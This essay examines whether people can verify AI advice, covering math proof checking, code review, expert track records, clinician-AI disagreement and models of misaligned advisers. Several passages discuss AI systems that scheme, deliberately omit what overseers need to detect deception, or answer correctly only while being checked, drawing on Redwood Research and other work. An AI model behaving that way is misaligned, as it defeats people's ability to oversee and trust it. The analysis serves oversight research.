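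Wentworth replied to Paulson that the buyer's ability to check the work is seldom why such purchases succeed. Usually the buyer could have done the job herself, only wants to keep up appearances, or is buying something standardised, like a simple will. Other experts can tell when somebody does standardised work badly, even if the clients can't. On Cook, he said the test is whether an executive could have done each individual piece of the work, down to the level of standard components, even if she could not have done all of it. He guessed that Steve Jobs passed this test and Cook did not, and that Boeing's planes are probably "wildly suboptimal".

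Those are guesses that he did not support with measurements. Also, an aeroplane whose design could be better still flies, so its buyer is not in the same position as the client in the sketch.

Being able to do each piece is a stricter requirement than being able to check it. A commenter called DirectedEvolution observed that President Kennedy could have offered a prize for a moon landing without knowing how to design a rocket, because anybody could see whether the astronauts landed and came home. Similarly, a conventional trial can show people that a vaccine works even if they could never have developed it. On this view, a non-expert can buy original work if she can verify success, describe the result well enough to offer a reward for it, and attract someone capable of achieving it. Wentworth agreed with most of this.

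One of Wentworth's examples fits DirectedEvolution's account better than his own. Wentworth's uncle, who runs a septic business, paid someone to write an app for keeping track of customers, and it turned out slow and full of bugs. The uncle can't program, but he noticed the problems, though only after he had paid for the app. He couldn't tell beforehand which developers were competent, and he couldn't afford to pay for a whole app each time to find out.

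Another commenter, Simon Fischer, joked that Wentworth's argument would prove P = NP. Wentworth replied that complexity theory starts from a formally specified problem, so the question of whether the specification matches what people want doesn't arise. Fischer then suggested that the real obstacle in alignment is our inability to specify and verify a solution, which is compatible with checking being easier in general. Wentworth called this fair. He remained fairly confident that the client's predicament is common and that alignment research is a central example of it, but was less sure that he had explained it properly.

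By the end, the two sides disagreed less about the principle than about how many tasks it covers. Wentworth still holds that people who understand alignment better will be able to verify more of it, and his opponents that people can already verify some of it.

### What makes a recommendation checkable

The examples on both sides suggest four features that make checking easy. Suppose an AI adviser proposes a four-week rota for the nurses on a ward.

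The manager has a complete specification if she has written down every rule the rota must satisfy: at least four nurses every night, nobody on more than three nights in a row, and one free weekend each. She can check the rota against these rules without knowing how the adviser produced it. She can check one nurse or one night at a time, and share the work with a colleague. If she misses a clash, someone will complain within days, and she can change the following week's rota.

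The recommendation of surgery for the tumour patient has none of these features to the same degree. No document records how much the side effects would matter to her. The adviser can cite studies, but they concern other patients and don't amount to a proof. She can't judge the side effects separately from how aggressive the tumour is, because that affects what level of side effects is worth accepting. If she has the operation, she won't learn for years how it turned out, and she will never learn how monitoring would have gone.

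Not every task needs all four. Nobody can prove from a vaccine's design that it will work, but a trial provides feedback before most people have to decide whether to take it. Actions that take little money or effort and can be undone are easy to check in much the same way, because the person can try them and see what happens.

Even the easy cases still require the three abilities on the layered checklist. The ward manager can check the rota mechanically because someone with evaluative ability has already decided that free weekends matter and that four nurses are enough.

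### Why omissions are harder to see than errors

Checking advice may be nearly as hard as producing it when the mistake is an omission. A manager who reads every row of a nursing rota will find a nurse scheduled for five consecutive nights. But if the rules don't mention that one nurse on each shift must know how to give chemotherapy, no row will look wrong. To notice the gap, the manager has to think of the missing rule herself, which is part of the work of producing a good rota.

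The expected-value standard has the same problem. To confirm directly that no other option has a higher expected value, a person has to consider every option, and she can't tell from an adviser's list whether it is complete. But she needs only one better option to refute a recommendation. If someone had told the tumour patient about the harmless test, she could have confirmed from the figures in a minute that testing first was better than surgery or monitoring. Leike's software bug is likewise easy to confirm once someone points it out.

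A check that finds nothing is therefore worth only as much as the checker's chance of finding a flaw. Suppose that 20% of an adviser's reports contain a serious flaw, and that a reader notices 90% of errors but only 20% of omissions, and never raises a false alarm. If all the flaws are errors, the chance that a report is flawed after she has found nothing wrong is

$$\frac{0.2\times0.1}{0.2\times0.1+0.8}\approx 0.02.$$

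If all the flaws are omissions, it is $0.16/0.96$, or about 0.17, hardly better than before she started reading.

In a comment on Wentworth's post, aysja raised this problem about AI research. An AI system might propose a theory of interpretability (methods for working out what happens inside an AI system) that leaves out the one piece people would need to detect deception. An ignorant system could leave it out by accident, while a capable one working against its users could deliberately leave it out where they don't know what to measure.

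### Formal proof and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Checking comes closest to replacing expertise in mathematics. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, an author writes a theorem and its proof in code, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows. A mathematician who receives such a proof only needs to understand the technical terms in the theorem's statement, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*.

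A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended one. Suppose someone wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines primes as all odd numbers. The resulting statement is true and very easy to prove, and Lean would accept the proof. Only a person who knows what the conjecture is about and reads the definitions would notice that the proof is of a different statement.

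OpenAI has put this kind of checking under strain. On 6 October 2026 it released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). They came from an evaluation in which the company gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems. Most were produced by a fixed procedure that used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing per result (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledges that some results without a Lean version may contain faults.

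The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two relied. The company also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Nobody had yet had time to read all 722 manuscripts properly, so the three withdrawals reflect only the errors people had found and can't be used as an error rate.

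Mathematicians have since disagreed about the work. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about the majority that have no Lean version. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

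The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, had spared him technical difficulties in his own work. But by late November nobody had verified the proof, and he did not know whether anyone understood it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. He can see how useful the result would be to him, but he can't tell from that whether it is true.

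Even when a result has a Lean version, someone needs to establish what the program has checked. In September OpenAI published a separate proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, together with Lean code. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, in Hindustan Times, reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the code does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks that the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. The problem may well be solved, but a mathematician reading the paper can't take the Lean check as evidence that its argument is correct.

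Without formal proof, experts have to read the arguments themselves, and AI-written mathematics is hard to read critically. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford helps run First Proof, a challenge that tests AI systems on research-level problems. He told Scientific American, in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, that the first round had taught the team how hard the results can be to check. The systems made mistakes that no human who knew the meaning of the words would make. Readers usually assume that a writer who uses technical language fluently understands the basics, so they may not look for mistakes at that level. OpenAI, describing its own entries in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), also acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

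Few advisers work in a field where the proof assistant Lean could help. A hospital could use it to prove that the arithmetic behind a recommendation of surgery is correct. But the survival figures and the patient's dislike of the side effects would enter the proof as assumptions, and she most needs to judge those.

### Code review when output doubled

Software falls between the theorem and the operation in how easily it can be checked. Automated tests catch some faults within minutes, and programmers can often examine one part of a program at a time, but few programs have a complete specification. Most companies therefore ask a second programmer to review each pull request, a set of proposed changes to the program.

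He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI tools. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Because more people were also contributing, total volume grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

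| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests that developers merged into the program | 91% | 85% |

These percentages are shares of a growing total. If the "before" figures describe the same early-2025 period as the volume figure, the number of pull requests that received a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, and the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but roughly doubled the number they approved without commenting.

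None of this refutes the claim that checking is easier than producing. Suppose that a change takes four hours to write by hand and one hour to review. One reviewer can then keep up with four writers. If AI tools cut the writing to one hour, the same reviewer can keep up with only one writer, even though reviewing is no harder than before. The view compares the time needed for checking with the time a person would need to produce the work, but the amount that people have to check depends on how quickly the AI system produces it.

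He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests meant to undo an earlier change, called reverts, declined slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though it fell by six percentage points.

A steady merge rate is weak evidence of good judgement because it measures how readily reviewers accept changes, not how well they tell good changes from bad ones. Reviewers who approved everything without reading it would have a very high merge rate. He et al. similarly argue that the merge rate means little once review has become lenient or automated.

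Reverts are better evidence because they come after approval. But a faulty change leads to a revert only if somebody notices the fault and undoes the change instead of repairing it. Suppose that 4% of changes are faulty and developers notice and revert half of those, which gives a revert rate of 2%. If the faulty share rises to 6% but developers notice and revert only a third, the rate is still 2%. He and colleagues have no evidence that this happened, but they say that their measures span a short period and don't cover defects, incidents or how easy the code will be to maintain.

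The company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so its numbers may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI and found more mixed results. The rate of human review held steady at about 80% for pull requests with no trace of AI use. It was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces of AI, but this gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for much of it. For a group the paper calls fleet operators, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

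*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study, indicates that handing part of the review to AI tools does not remove the difficulty. Its interviews suggest that developers adopt the tools because they already have too much to review. In the survey, 89% said they check whether the AI's comments on a pull request are valid, so the tools also give them more to judge.

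The records at the company in He and colleagues' study can't show whether reviewers read the changes they approved without comment. A reviewer may have read every line and found nothing to add, or may have approved the change unread because she knew the developer or because the AI reviewer raised no objection.

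## The view that people should judge the adviser instead

If a reviewer approves a code change because she knows the developer, she has judged the developer rather than the code. People make many of their most important decisions this way. A patient who agrees to heart surgery rarely checks the surgeon's reasoning and could not assess it if she tried. But she can ask whether he is qualified, how many of these operations he has done and how they turned out. If the answers are good, she may well be right to accept his advice.

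On the third view, people should judge AI advisers the same way, by how often they have been right. A person needs more skill to use the layered checklist as her adviser improves, and the adviser's remaining mistakes may also become harder to spot. But once the right answers are known, counting how often an adviser gave them takes no more skill for a brilliant adviser than for a mediocre one.

### How a novice chooses between experts

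In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. John Hardwig argued that laypeople rely on experts blindly because they lack the experts' reasons. Goldman (2001) replies in *Experts* that a novice can lack an expert's reasons for a claim and still have her own reasons to think the expert's reasons are good. For example, a juror who did not see a crime can find out whether a witness was at the scene and how good his eyesight is.

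Goldman considers a novice faced with two experts who contradict each other. She has no opinion on the subject that she is willing to rely on. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use to decide which one to trust: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. He had human experts in mind, and some of this evidence is weaker when the adviser is an AI system.

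Credentials are somewhat weaker evidence of competence for an AI system than for a person. A medical licence shows that established doctors are satisfied with someone's command of the field's methods and basic facts, but it also relies on abilities that human candidates share. Someone who can answer exam questions about kidney disease can usually also notice when a patient has become confused. An AI system that passes the same exam may lack abilities that the examiners never thought to test because every human candidate has them. A trial of that particular system, on patients like those it will advise on, would be a closer equivalent to a doctor's licence. In a master's thesis, *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, DuVall (2026) assesses language models against eleven criteria for credible expertise and concludes that they meet the standard only in limited circumstances.

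Agreement among experts is valuable only if they are partly independent. Suppose expert $X$ asserts a hypothesis $H$ and a second expert, $Y$, agrees. Goldman shows that $Y$'s agreement adds support only if this ratio is above 1:

$$\frac{P(Y\text{ agrees}\mid X\text{ asserts }H,\ H\text{ is true})}{P(Y\text{ agrees}\mid X\text{ asserts }H,\ H\text{ is false})}$$

A guru's devoted followers agree with him whether he is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 and their agreement adds no evidence, however many of them there are. For the tumour patient, her adviser's recommendation of surgery raised the probability that her tumour was aggressive from 0.2 to 0.53. If a second system with the same error rates also recommends surgery, the probability rises to 0.84 if its errors are independent of the first's, but stays at 0.53 if it is a copy of the first under another brand name. Many AI advisers learn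 from much the same text, and some are built on the same underlying model, so a person who asks three chatbots may get something closer to one independent opinion than three.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. An expert's followers could count as evidence that he is good if, for example, many capable people chose to follow him after looking into his work. This helps less with AI systems, since a company may build its product on a model because the model is cheap.

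An expert's interests can distort even sincere advice. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI system has no salary or reputation to protect, but its developer has both, and the people who sell it may profit from what it recommends. A patient can sometimes find out who paid for a system, which is easier than assessing its medical advice. Detecting a bias that affects a whole field, such as a habit of overstating results to attract funding, is much harder for her.

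Skill in argument is probably the weakest of the five kinds of evidence for judging AI advisers. Goldman thinks a novice can learn something from a debate she only half understands. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. He warns against relying on quick, smooth replies, since a well-coached witness can produce them without knowing much. Language models reply quickly and smoothly whether they are right or wrong.

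An adviser that gives no reasons deprives the novice of even this evidence. Boyd (2023), in *Black-Box Expertise and AI Discourse*, argues that human experts who hide their reasoning are harder to tell from everyone else, because non-experts judge expertise partly by how people explain themselves and respond to criticism. His example is McKinsey's estimate that generative AI could add up to $4.4 trillion to the world economy, for which the consultancy cited a "proprietary database" and more than 100 experts it did not name.

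Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. To score a track record, a novice has to know which answers were right. She can sometimes learn this without expertise, because some questions that only experts can answer today will be easy for anybody to answer later. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. A novice who sees someone make many such predictions correctly can infer that the person knows something.

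Track records carry over to AI advisers better than any of the other four. A hospital can run the same version of a program on thousands of old scans with known diagnoses, a test it could not give a surgeon. Someone still has to interpret the result, because a program that did well on the test cases may do worse on patients unlike them. Wentworth's complaint that a client needs some expertise to tell experts from impostors therefore applies here too. But a regulator can do this work once for millions of patients, whereas someone judging recommendations directly has to assess each one.

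### What a single chess move reveals

An argument from chess suggests that a person who has no track record to consult would learn very little about how good an adviser is from a single recommendation. Chess ratings run from about 800 for a weak player to about 3,500 for the best chess programs. A 300-point gap is enough to tell two players apart reasonably well, so the scale has nine or ten distinguishable levels.

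Suppose a game has 30 moves that contribute equally and independently to the result. The stronger player's advantage grows in proportion to the number of moves, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. One move therefore separates two players about 5.5 ($\sqrt{30}$) times less clearly than a whole game does, and the nine or ten levels shrink to fewer than two. Someone who saw one recommended move from each of two engines could hardly ever tell which engine was stronger, even if she could score both moves perfectly.

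In most positions in a real game, two good engines recommend equally good moves, and the result depends on the few positions where one of them goes wrong. An observer can then learn nearly as much from a single move as from a whole game, but only if she recognises the pivotal position and the better move. A weak player might even favour the weaker engine because its moves look more like her own.

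The chess figures are rough, but ordinary statistics give a similar answer for other advice. Suppose one adviser is right 90% of the time and another 80%. If a person sees a hundred scored cases from each, the expected ten-point gap is only about twice its standard error, so she could still occasionally mistake the worse adviser for the better one. This favours the third view over judging an adviser by one answer, but it also shows that a useful track record must be long.

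### When the doctor and the AI system disagree

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a case that shows how several philosophical positions differ. A 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A scan shows a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. Doctors usually treat lung clots with blood thinners, but this patient has chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. The evidence on whether such small clots need treatment is mixed, and clinical guidelines leave the choice to the doctor.

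An imaginary AI system called PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker, an experienced doctor, prefers to give no treatment and monitor the patient closely. PE-TER performs about as well as human clinicians, who have used it routinely for more than five years. The patient has told Dr Parker about bad experiences with blood thinners.

Computational reliabilism is the view that a reliably correct computational process can justify a belief, even for someone who doesn't understand how the process works. Ferrario and colleagues use this view to argue for relying on signs of reliability. They treat reliability as a matter of degree, and as a property of a process repeated over many cases, not of a single output. Dr Parker can therefore have good reason to take PE-TER's recommendation seriously without knowing how the system produced it. But her own judgement is about equally reliable,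 so reliabilism supports both recommendations about equally. Assessing reliability also requires a standard of success, and Pozzi and colleagues note that accuracy is a better measure of diagnoses than of treatment recommendations.

Pre-emption is a stronger position, which the philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends for human authorities. It requires a person to replace her own reasons with the authority's view, not just add that view to them. The main argument for it is that if the authority is right more often than she is, mixing in her own reasons will mostly pull her away from correct answers. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) sets out the same position for AI systems and then argues against it.

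Pre-emption gives Dr Parker no guidance in this case, because PE-TER is no better than she is. If it were clearly better, pre-emption would require her to disregard what the patient told her when forming her view of the treatment, even though PE-TER may never have received that information. The patient's position is stranger, because Dr Parker and PE-TER both have far more medical knowledge than the patient and so both qualify as authorities, but their recommendations conflict.

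Lange thinks pre-emption is more dangerous with AI systems than with people. Users who know that a system performs well may assume it has already considered everything they know. People who get their information mainly through AI systems may have no independent way to notice that those systems are unreliable. A doctor who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained output has no medical reasons left.

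In his alternative, the total evidence account, the AI system's output is one reason among others. He turns this into a rule under which people defer by default but withhold or revisit their deference in any of four circumstances:

- the question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
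- the person has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Dr Parker is a comparably reliable authority who disagrees, and she knows about the patient's earlier experiences, so the third and fourth conditions apply. The first might apply too, because Pozzi and colleagues describe PE-TER as relying on results from stable and generally healthy patients, which may not suit someone with kidney disease and a history of bleeding. Under Lange's rule, Dr Parker should therefore not defer to PE-TER, but the rule does not specify how much weight she should still give its output. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that the output might lead her to reconsider and choose a short course of blood thinners, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than the full dose.

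A calculation shows when weighing the evidence does better than pre-emption. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the adviser is right 90% of the time, the person is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the adviser is right is

$$\frac{0.9\times0.2}{0.9\times0.2+0.1\times0.8}\approx0.69.$$

The person should still accept the adviser's answer, so both positions lead to the same choice, but she should be less confident than the adviser's record alone would suggest. Now suppose that in this case she has unusually strong evidence, of a kind that is right 97% of the time. When such evidence conflicts with the adviser's answer, the adviser is right only about 22% of the time, so she should reject its answer. Weighing her own evidence against the adviser's answer helps her only if she can tell her strong evidence from her ordinary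 opinions. If she overrates her evidence, she would do better to let the adviser's view replace her own.

In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) argues that people have "reflective knowledge" only if they understand the basis on which a claim counts as true or, failing that, consistently evaluate the reliability of its source. Relying on a process that happens to be reliable is not enough. Hila also argues that people have a duty to apply these standards in their own fields. Hila accepts that language models can pass on information reliably, but worries that this reliability will discourage people from trying to understand the information.

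Dr Parker meets the first standard for her own plan because she can explain it. To accept PE-TER's plan, she would have to learn the reasons for it or keep checking how PE-TER's recommendations turn out. Five years of routine use would not be enough if nobody had compared the recommendations with what happened to the patients.

Another proposal is to ask a second doctor whenever the first disagrees with an AI system. This would give Dr Parker some of Goldman's second kind of evidence. Pozzi and colleagues object that treatment for a clot in the lung must start promptly, and that the second doctor might disagree with both the first doctor and the system. They add that doctors should not assume one side's authority must settle a disagreement, because both sides may be wrong or partly right.

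### An adviser that may have other aims

The calculation about Dr Parker's kind of disagreement treats the adviser's errors as honest mistakes. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) work out how a cautious person should use an adviser that may be misaligned, meaning that its aims differ from hers. In their model, the adviser is aligned with a known probability $\alpha$, in which case it truthfully reports how likely it thinks each possibility is. Otherwise it can report anything.

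The person makes no assumption about how a misaligned adviser would behave, so she looks for the rule with the best guaranteed result. Let $\sigma$ be her rule for acting on reports, $u$ how good the outcome is for her, and $\beta$ a misaligned adviser's way of choosing its reports. She chooses $\sigma$ to make this as large as possible:

$$V(\sigma)=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{truthful},\,\sigma}[u]+(1-\alpha)\inf_{\beta}\mathbb{E}_{\beta,\sigma}[u].$$

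The second term is the worst average outcome that a misaligned adviser could cause. Dworczak and Smolin prove that every optimal rule is equivalent to using a trust region, a connected set of reports that the person takes at face value. If a report falls inside the region, she combines it with her own information using Bayes' theorem. If it falls outside, she proceeds as if the adviser had reported the nearest point on the region's edge.

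An invented example shows where the edge comes from. A patient thinks there is a 50% chance that a drug will help her and has no other information. Her adviser finds out the answer in half of all cases and learns nothing in the rest. It is aligned with probability 0.8. Consider 200 such consultations:

1. The adviser is aligned in 160. It reports 50% in 80 of them, certainty that the drug will help in 40, and certainty that it won't in 40.
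2. The adviser is misaligned in 40. In a worst case, it reports the opposite of the truth in the 20 where it knows the answer. In the other 20 it claims certainty anyway, half the time in each direction.
3. The patient therefore receives 60 reports that the drug will certainly help. Of these, 40 are honest, 10 are lies, and 10 are guesses, of which 5 are right by luck.
4. The drug helps in 45 of those 60 cases, or 75%.

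If the harm to her grows with the square of the error in the probability she acts on, her best trust region runs from 25% to 75%. She accepts a report of 50% and treats "it will certainly help" as 75%. If she reacted more strongly to extreme reports, a misaligned adviser could do her more harm. The drawback is that she also discounts an aligned adviser that really is certain.

When only two states of the world are possible, the region shrinks to the person's starting belief if $\alpha$ is below one half, so she should ignore the adviser. As $\alpha$ rises towards 1, the region widens towards full trust. With many possible states, advice can be worth having at a much lower $\alpha$, sometimes as low as one divided by the number of states.

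The rule is less useful for yes-or-no decisions. A person with only two possible actions and no information of her own generally does best to trust every report or ignore them all. Clipping extreme reports makes more sense when her response can vary by degrees, as with a dose. The calculation also requires her to know $\alpha$, which nobody can determine from a record of correct answers, because a misaligned adviser might answer correctly for as long as someone is checking.

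### Rare decisions, changed conditions and different values

Even an honest adviser's track record can be too short to help. Governments and hospitals make some of their gravest decisions only a few times. If an adviser has made no serious error in 30 comparable cases, its true rate of serious errors could still be nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. When a mistake can't be undone, people also can't safely build a record by testing the adviser on real decisions.

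People who favour judging the adviser can point to its record on similar but more common decisions, or test it on historical cases. Either would be much better than nothing, but someone who knows the subject has to decide whether the cases are similar. Historical cases are also a poor test if the system learned their outcomes in training.

An adviser's long record may stop being relevant when conditions change. Ferrario and colleagues note that researchers know little about how well the measured performance of people working with AI systems survives software updates, new kinds of data or changes in how those people work. Hospitals can retest a system after each update and monitor its results, which would catch a general decline, but a failure confined to one group of patients is easier to miss. If an adviser is right for 96% of patients without kidney disease but only 50% of those with it,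 and one in twenty patients has the disease, its overall score is still about 94%. A doctor has to know that kidney disease matters before she asks for the separate figure, so she still needs the first layer of the checklist when she judges the adviser.

The third layer is even harder to replace with a track record, because whoever scores the record must decide what counts as success. Suppose PE-TER's developers had counted a missed clot as ten times worse than a serious bleed. The system could score very well by that standard and still give poor advice to a patient who fears a bleed more than a clot. A record might show that its forecasts were accurate, but the patient would still have to say which outcome was worse.

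### Conditions for deferring anyway

People routinely accept advice from experts whose aims differ slightly from theirs. Many clients do better with a financial adviser than without one, even though he charges fees they would rather not pay. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) examine when it is rational to rely on such an expert. They study delegation, in which the other party makes the choice. Someone who accepts every recommendation without judging it is in much the same position as someone who delegates.

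On this view, what a person needs from an agent depends on how much she delegates. If she is prepared to hand over any decision to an agent that shares her values, she must totally trust its beliefs, which means that for any quantity $X$ and any threshold $t$, if she learns that the agent expects $X$ to be at least $t$, she must expect the same. If the agent's values may differ from hers, delegating every decision also requires those values to match hers almost perfectly. The requirements are much weaker if she delegates only a particular kind of decision. She can then weigh the accuracy of the agent's beliefs, how closely its values match hers, and its reach, meaning the options and problems open to it, against one another.

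In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it closed and get nothing. By herself she would always open it, for an average of 2. Bob knows more because he learns one of the two values that the box doesn't contain. But he gets either 4 more or 3 less than Alice from opening it, and she doesn't know which. If Bob shared her aims, his choices would earn her an average of about 2.33. With his actual aims they earn her about 1.92, so she should decide for herself.

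Misalignment can be harmless with different numbers. If Bob got only half a point more than Alice from opening the box, or one point less, he would open it in the same circumstances as a perfectly aligned agent, and delegating would again earn her 2.33. The remaining difference in their aims might still change a decision about another box, so Alice could trust him with this box but not with every decision she faces.

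An agent that has access to better options may be worth using even if it is no more accurate and somewhat misaligned, but one with access to worse options can do more damage. Herrmann and colleagues assume that both parties maximise expected utility, which they acknowledge is rarely true in practice, particularly for AI systems based on neural networks.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers a far larger handover, in which AI systems would do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing major risks and making strategic decisions. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sets these conditions:

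- The systems must not be scheming, that is, secretly working against the people who rely on them.
- They must be aligned and competent even on messy, conceptually confusing work that people can't check well.
- They must be wise, which includes having sound beliefs on subjects where feedback is poor or absent.
- They should be only slightly more capable than the work requires, because more capable systems are harder to oversee and more likely to be schemers.

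The AI systems should also remain correctable by some group of people, who would keep control of long-term decisions about values. Redwood Research says deferring in a rush would pose huge risks, and it would much prefer more time for safety work. If there is no time, it thinks deferring fully to systems just capable enough for the job is probably the best strategy.

The problems with track records would be most severe for anyone who had to confirm these conditions, because the second and third concern work whose results people can't reliably score. Redwood Research mostly treats scheming as a separate problem that someone else has dealt with. It also assumes that tests are not misleading, as they would be if a system behaved differently when it recognised a test. Those assumptions leave out much of what makes a powerful adviser hard to judge.

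Redwood Research also describes partial deference, in which people rely fully on AI systems for some tasks and keep others under human control. It expects this to matter well before full deference does. If AI systems were safe to rely on for everything except strategic choices, people could keep making those choices until later systems were good enough to make them.

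## Whether knowledge lets people tell good advice from bad

People who hand some decisions to AI systems and keep others will still receive advice on the decisions they keep. According to the layered checklist, they first need knowledge to judge that advice. If so, people who know a subject well should be better at accepting right recommendations about it and rejecting wrong ones. Researchers have tested this with radiologists, recruiters, judges and board game players, and some arithmetic makes their results easier to interpret.

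### How good a judge has to be

Suppose an adviser is right with probability $p$. A person accepts its right recommendations at rate $a$ and rejects its wrong ones at rate $r$. After rejecting a wrong one, she finds the right answer herself with probability $q$. If rejecting a right recommendation always leaves her with a wrong answer, the share of cases in which she ends up right is

$$pa+(1-p)rq.$$

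Suppose an adviser is right 80% of the time. The person it advises accepts 90% of its right recommendations and rejects 40% of its wrong ones, and she finds the right answer for half of the wrong ones she rejects. Out of 100 recommendations, she rejects eight right ones and corrects only four of the 20 wrong ones, so she ends up right in 76 cases. She would have been right in 80 if she had accepted everything. She can tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not well enough to improve on the adviser.

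Her judgement improves on the adviser's only if she corrects more wrong recommendations than she rejects right ones, which means that

$$1-a<\frac{1-p}{p}\,rq.$$

The table applies this to a much better judge, who rejects 80% of wrong recommendations and then finds the right answer half the time.

| Adviser is right | Right recommendations she can afford to reject | Gain in accuracy if she rejects none of them |
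|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 in 1,000 | 8 points |
| 90% | 44 in 1,000 | 4 points |
| 95% | 21 in 1,000 | 2 points |
| 98% | 8 in 1,000 | 0.8 points |

If the adviser is right 98% of the time, she must wrongly reject fewer than about one in 120 of its right recommendations to do better than accepting them all. As advisers improve, a person of fixed ability has fewer errors to catch and less room to make her own.

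The formula treats all mistakes as equally harmful, but often some do more harm than others. If following a wrong recommendation does 20 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the same judge is worth having even if she rejects almost one in six of that adviser's right recommendations. A hospital might sensibly want her to check prescriptions for dangerous overdoses, even though she would lower the overall share of correct answers.

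Two of the formula's terms also depend on the kind of question. On a yes-or-no question, $q$ is 1 because rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one. When several treatments work equally well, someone who rejects a right recommendation may still choose another right one.

### Results from hundreds of experiments

Advice can help people even if they don't improve on it. Someone who would be right 60% of the time alone gains a lot if she is right 76% of the time with advice, even though she would do better still by accepting all of it.

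In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in Hedges' $g$, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. People working with an AI system did better than people alone ($g=0.64$), but worse than the better of people alone or the system alone ($g=-0.23$).

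The second result depended heavily on whether people or the system did better alone. The combination outperformed both when people were better ($g=0.46$), but did worse than the system alone when the system was better ($g=-0.54$). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust their own opinion over the system's, which is what one would expect from the checklist.

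They illustrate this with an experiment that used the same pool of participants, the same screen layout and AI systems with the same accuracy (73%) on different tasks. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the system, which was worse than the system's own score. They would have done just as well by accepting a random 91% of its verdicts and rejecting the rest. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the system. To reach 90%, they must have found the right answer in at least 63% of the cases that the system got wrong.

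Part of the overall pattern could arise even if people couldn't tell good advice from bad. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the human-AI systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied. A person who ignored all advice would match the better of the two when she outperformed the AI, and fall short when the AI outperformed her. But ignoring advice can't explain why people working with the AI sometimes did better than either alone, as they did with the birds. They must have accepted right recommendations more readily than wrong ones.

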